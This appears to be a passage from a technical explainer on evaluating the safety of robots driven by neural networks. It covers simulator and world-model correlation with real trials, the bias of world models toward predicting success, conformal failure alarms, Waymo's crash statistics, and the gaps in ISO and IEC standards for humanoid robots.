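Some AI safety researchers argue that these tools provide only estimates, not guarantees, when applied to robots. A simulator replaces the copy of the environment, but it never quite matches the real room. A log records what the robot's sensors and networks reported, which may differ from what was there. Nobody can undo a burn or pause a falling pan while a person reviews the robot's next action.

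I think this is right about robots but makes software sound somewhat easier to verify than it is. An agent that sends an email or makes a payment can't take it back either, and a copy of a website doesn't include the people who use it. For both robots and software, once a new version acts differently from the old one, replaying a recording no longer shows what would have happened next.

Robots even have one advantage, since known mechanics governs much of what happens next. The practical question is how good the estimates are.

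### Predicting real performance from simulation

Instead of testing a robot in a real room, researchers can use a physics simulator, which computes motion from equations, or a learned world model, which predicts what the robot's cameras will show. To check either substitute, they run the same controllers in it and on real robots, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

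*MolmoSpaces* (2026) and *X2Real* (2026) each introduce a physics simulator, while *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing ones using five VLAs. The learned world models include those in *PlayWorld* (2026), *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026).

| Substitute | Size of the comparison | Correlation with real robots |
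|---|---|---|
| *MolmoSpaces*, physics | 752 real attempts to pick something up | 0.96 |
| *X2Real*, physics | One copied real scene, several tasks | 0.74 for success, 0.84 for progress |
| REALM, physics | 5 VLAs; 1,115 real runs shared by three simulators | 0.79 |
| VLA-Arena, physics | Same real runs | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER, physics | Same real runs | 0.40 |
| *PlayWorld*, learned | 20 real and 50 generated runs per controller | 0.88 |
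| Jeon and colleagues, learned | 8 controllers, 4,186 generated runs | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, learned | 6 controllers, 90 sessions each | 0.98 |

The best of these figures help a developer choose between two controllers. Jeon and colleagues reproduced a public leaderboard of real robots in 100 hours on one graphics processor.

These substitutes for real trials are much weaker evidence of safety, because a correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted rates are accurate. If three robots fail in 10%, 20% and 30% of real runs and a simulator predicts 1%, 2% and 3%, the correlation is 1 even though every prediction is too low by a factor of ten. Published comparisons have found errors in both directions. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind compared eight versions of a VLA in a video model and in more than 1,600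 real trials. The video model ranked them well but predicted success rates that were too low. The world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were, though that comparison had only five real runs per task and controller.

Small samples are another problem. REALM's correlation was 0.87 when researchers changed the layout of objects. With only five VLAs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.99, so even this result is consistent with no correlation. Correlations were also below average for some types of change, falling to 0.09 in SIMPLER for changes in wording and to 0.24 in VLA-Arena for changes in appearance.

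A high correlation can also come from a test that is too easy. Jeon and colleagues edited real pictures to look like spacecraft, mines and operating rooms, and ran the eight controllers in the generated scenes. The scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the leaderboard from ordinary rooms. This suggests that good controllers tend to score well in any generated scene. It doesn't show that the model predicts what a robot would do in a mine, because nobody tested a robot in one. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received each controller's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the test didn't include closed-loop control.

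### Errors that make robots look safer

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether world models reproduce failures as well as overall scores. They compared seven models with a physics simulator, which they used as the reference because they could rerun it under controlled changes. The best model's success rates correlated at 0.60 with the simulator's, compared with 0.94 for a second round of runs in the simulator itself. They calculated the correlation separately for each task, which is a harder test than comparing averages over many tasks.

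They also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change made a controller much less reliable. The seven models understated the drop in reliability in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

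Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a similar bias. They altered successful movements, for example by loosening the grip, and kept 484 that failed in a simulator. A released world model scored 79% of these on the success side of its scale. On a real arm, a model trained only on successful demonstrations predicted an outcome closer to success for 27 of 30 failing movements.

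Training on verified failures reduced these figures to about 30% in the simulator and 10 of 30 on the arm. But in the simulator, the model also classified 38% of successful movements as failures, up from 31%, so part of the improvement came from predicting failure more often in general. Developers should include failures in the training data, but I wouldn't rely on a world model to estimate how rare a dangerous failure is.

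As with the camera surrogates, simulation is more convincing when it finds a problem that researchers can recreate. In the DeepMind study, researchers edited hazards into pictures of a workspace and ran the robot in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. However, the episodes lasted only eight seconds, and the model sometimes made objects appear from nowhere.

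### Combining simulated and real trials

Badithela and colleagues developed a way to use an imperfect simulator without having to trust it. They run many simulated trials, repeat some of them on the real robot, and use the pairs to correct the simulator's error:

estimated success = average simulated success + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

If the robot succeeds in 80% of simulated trials, and paired real and simulated trials show real success 10 percentage points lower, the estimate is 70%. The method also gives a confidence interval that remains valid when the simulator is poor, because large disagreements within the pairs widen the interval. Both sets of trials must come from the conditions in which the robot will work. In experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%.

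This saving doesn't extend to rare failures. If the simulator never shows a failure, the real failure rate is just the rate of failures the simulator misses. To show that this rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs about 30,000 real trials without a failure, each paired with a simulated one. Simulation can replace those real trials only if the engineer assumes something about the simulator's accuracy that the real trials haven't shown.

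### Alarms with a known error rate

A company can also try to detect failures while the robot is working. Conformal prediction is a popular way to set the alarm threshold, because it gives a guarantee without any assumption about how the network works:

1. Developers record 99 successful runs and give each a score, such as the most unusual that the network's internal signals became at any point in the run.
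2. They sort the scores and set the threshold at the 95th lowest.
3. When the robot is working, it raises an alarm if the score goes above the threshold.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. In 2025 Gu and colleagues used conformal prediction this way in SAFE, a failure detector for VLAs.

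As with UNISafe, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. To limit missed failures as well, developers would need to record 99 failed runs and set the threshold at the fifth lowest score, so that the alarm misses at most 5% of similar failures. They could do this for dropped cups, but it would be unethical to record 99 runs in which the robot scalds someone.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that new cases resemble the recorded ones. That assumption no longer holds when a robot moves to another home or encounters a printed patch. Developers can record new runs in the new home and reset the threshold, but until they do, the 5% false-alarm rate is not justified. That rate is also an average, so one household could get most of the false alarms while the others get almost none.

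### What Waymo's record shows

Driverless cars provide by far the most physical evidence about robots that rely on neural networks. Fortune reported that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. At an average of 20 miles per hour, driving that far would take about 13.5 million hours, or 27,000 times the 500 hours in the first example.

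This distance is enough to measure injury crashes fairly precisely. If human drivers had three injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have had 810 over this distance, and Waymo's cars would have had about 146. Chance alone could move Waymo's count up or down by about 24, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. Deaths are much rarer, at a little over one per 100 million miles for US drivers. That is about three over this distance, which is too few for a firm comparison. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock at RAND calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers.

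Several things made this evidence possible. The cars all do the same job, and miles driven are a sensible measure of it. Police reports show how often people crash on similar roads, and US regulators require companies to report crashes of driverless cars. Waymo could also start with a person behind the wheel, choose the streets, and expand gradually. A car in trouble, unlike a drone, can usually brake.

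Waymo made the comparison itself, although outsiders can check crash reports. The software also changed many times over those miles, so the figure describes many versions rather than the current one. It is useful evidence for the company's way of developing and releasing software, but it can't guarantee that the next version will be as safe. It also doesn't cover conditions that were rare in those miles, as the freeway closures in November showed.

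Robot foundation models could accumulate operating hours quickly. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. If all 82,000 worked at once, they would complete a combined 500 hours in 22 seconds. But those hours would come from different bodies, models, homes and tasks, so they wouldn't combine into a single result.

There is also no human baseline for household work, because nobody records how many injuries people cause per thousand hours of tidying. The risk varies by chore too, since an hour of folding towels is much less dangerous than an hour of cooking. A household robot's mistakes can be harder to count than crashes, which leave damage that someone has to report. For example, a robot that puts bleach next to an acidic cleaner may leave nothing to count until much later. Waymo's method would transfer best to a robot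 that does one job in many similar places, such as unloading trucks, but most of these companies want to sell a more general robot.

### What safety standards require

Safety standards provide evidence based more on design than on counting failures. ISO 10218 has one part for companies that make industrial robots and one for those that install them. It requires a risk assessment, as well as protective functions such as emergency stops and monitored speed limits, and specifies how reliable those functions must be.

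IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, such as a circuit that detects a person and applies the brakes. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 less than one per 10 million. Showing by testing alone that a function meets level 2 would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years on one machine. Level 3 would take ten times as long. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of components, add backup channels, and follow prescribed methods for designing and checking the software.

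This approach doesn't fit a VLA. Engineers can measure how often relays wear out by testing thousands of identical ones. A VLA can put a soft toy on a hot stove without any part having worn out, and the same weights will probably make the same mistake in every robot that uses them. No accepted method converts tests of such a network into a safety integrity level. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI mainly as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at levels 2 to 4. The 2024 ISO and IEC technical report on AI in safety functions gives guidance rather than requirements.

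Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping the network out of the safety function. A separate sensor and brake then have to protect people whatever the network commands, as in the stopping-distance example. A certificate for such a robot can be sound, but it covers only the sensor and brake, not the network's decisions.

### Standards for humanoids

Humanoids make this separation harder. ISO's draft standard 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Developers now often train the controller that keeps such a robot upright too, but they can't simply leave it out of the safety function, because people's safety depends partly on it. The draft's published scope does not mention learned controllers.

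According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots used in industry. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry. A new standard for these robots was still a committee draft in June 2026 and had yet to go through public enquiry and final approval. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a project to adopt it in Europe began in March 2026.

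Even when finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Homes fall under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. ISO drafted a revision, *Robotics* (2024), but had not published the final version by April 2026. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

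No certificate can yet show that a humanoid meets an international standard for balancing robots, because no such standard is finished. Certifiers can assess its battery, electrical parts and emergency stop against other standards. They can also assess a fenced work area, where the fence protects people outside it regardless of what the robot does. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months and considers the rules far from ready, though the article relies heavily on a company that sells training data.

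One way to let a robot work without a fence is to give it a posture in which it can safely stop. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. Kneeling reduces the distance it could fall. A certifier could test this reaction separately from the network that plans the robot's work, but would have to check both how the robot detects people and how it drops to its knees.

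Other new standards mostly measure ability. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (iXBT, 2026) reports on an international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (Beijing Daily, 2026), they require a one-armed grasp to succeed at least 90% of the time with rigid objects and 85% with fragile or easily deformed ones. A tester can show a 90% success rate with 29 successful grasps in a row.

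The Chinese standards also recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. An engineer can enforce that limit on any humanoid that reliably detects people, whatever its network has learned. The 85% success threshold for fragile objects depends on which objects the tester chooses, and a robot that meets it may still fail with 15 of every 100 glasses it picks up.
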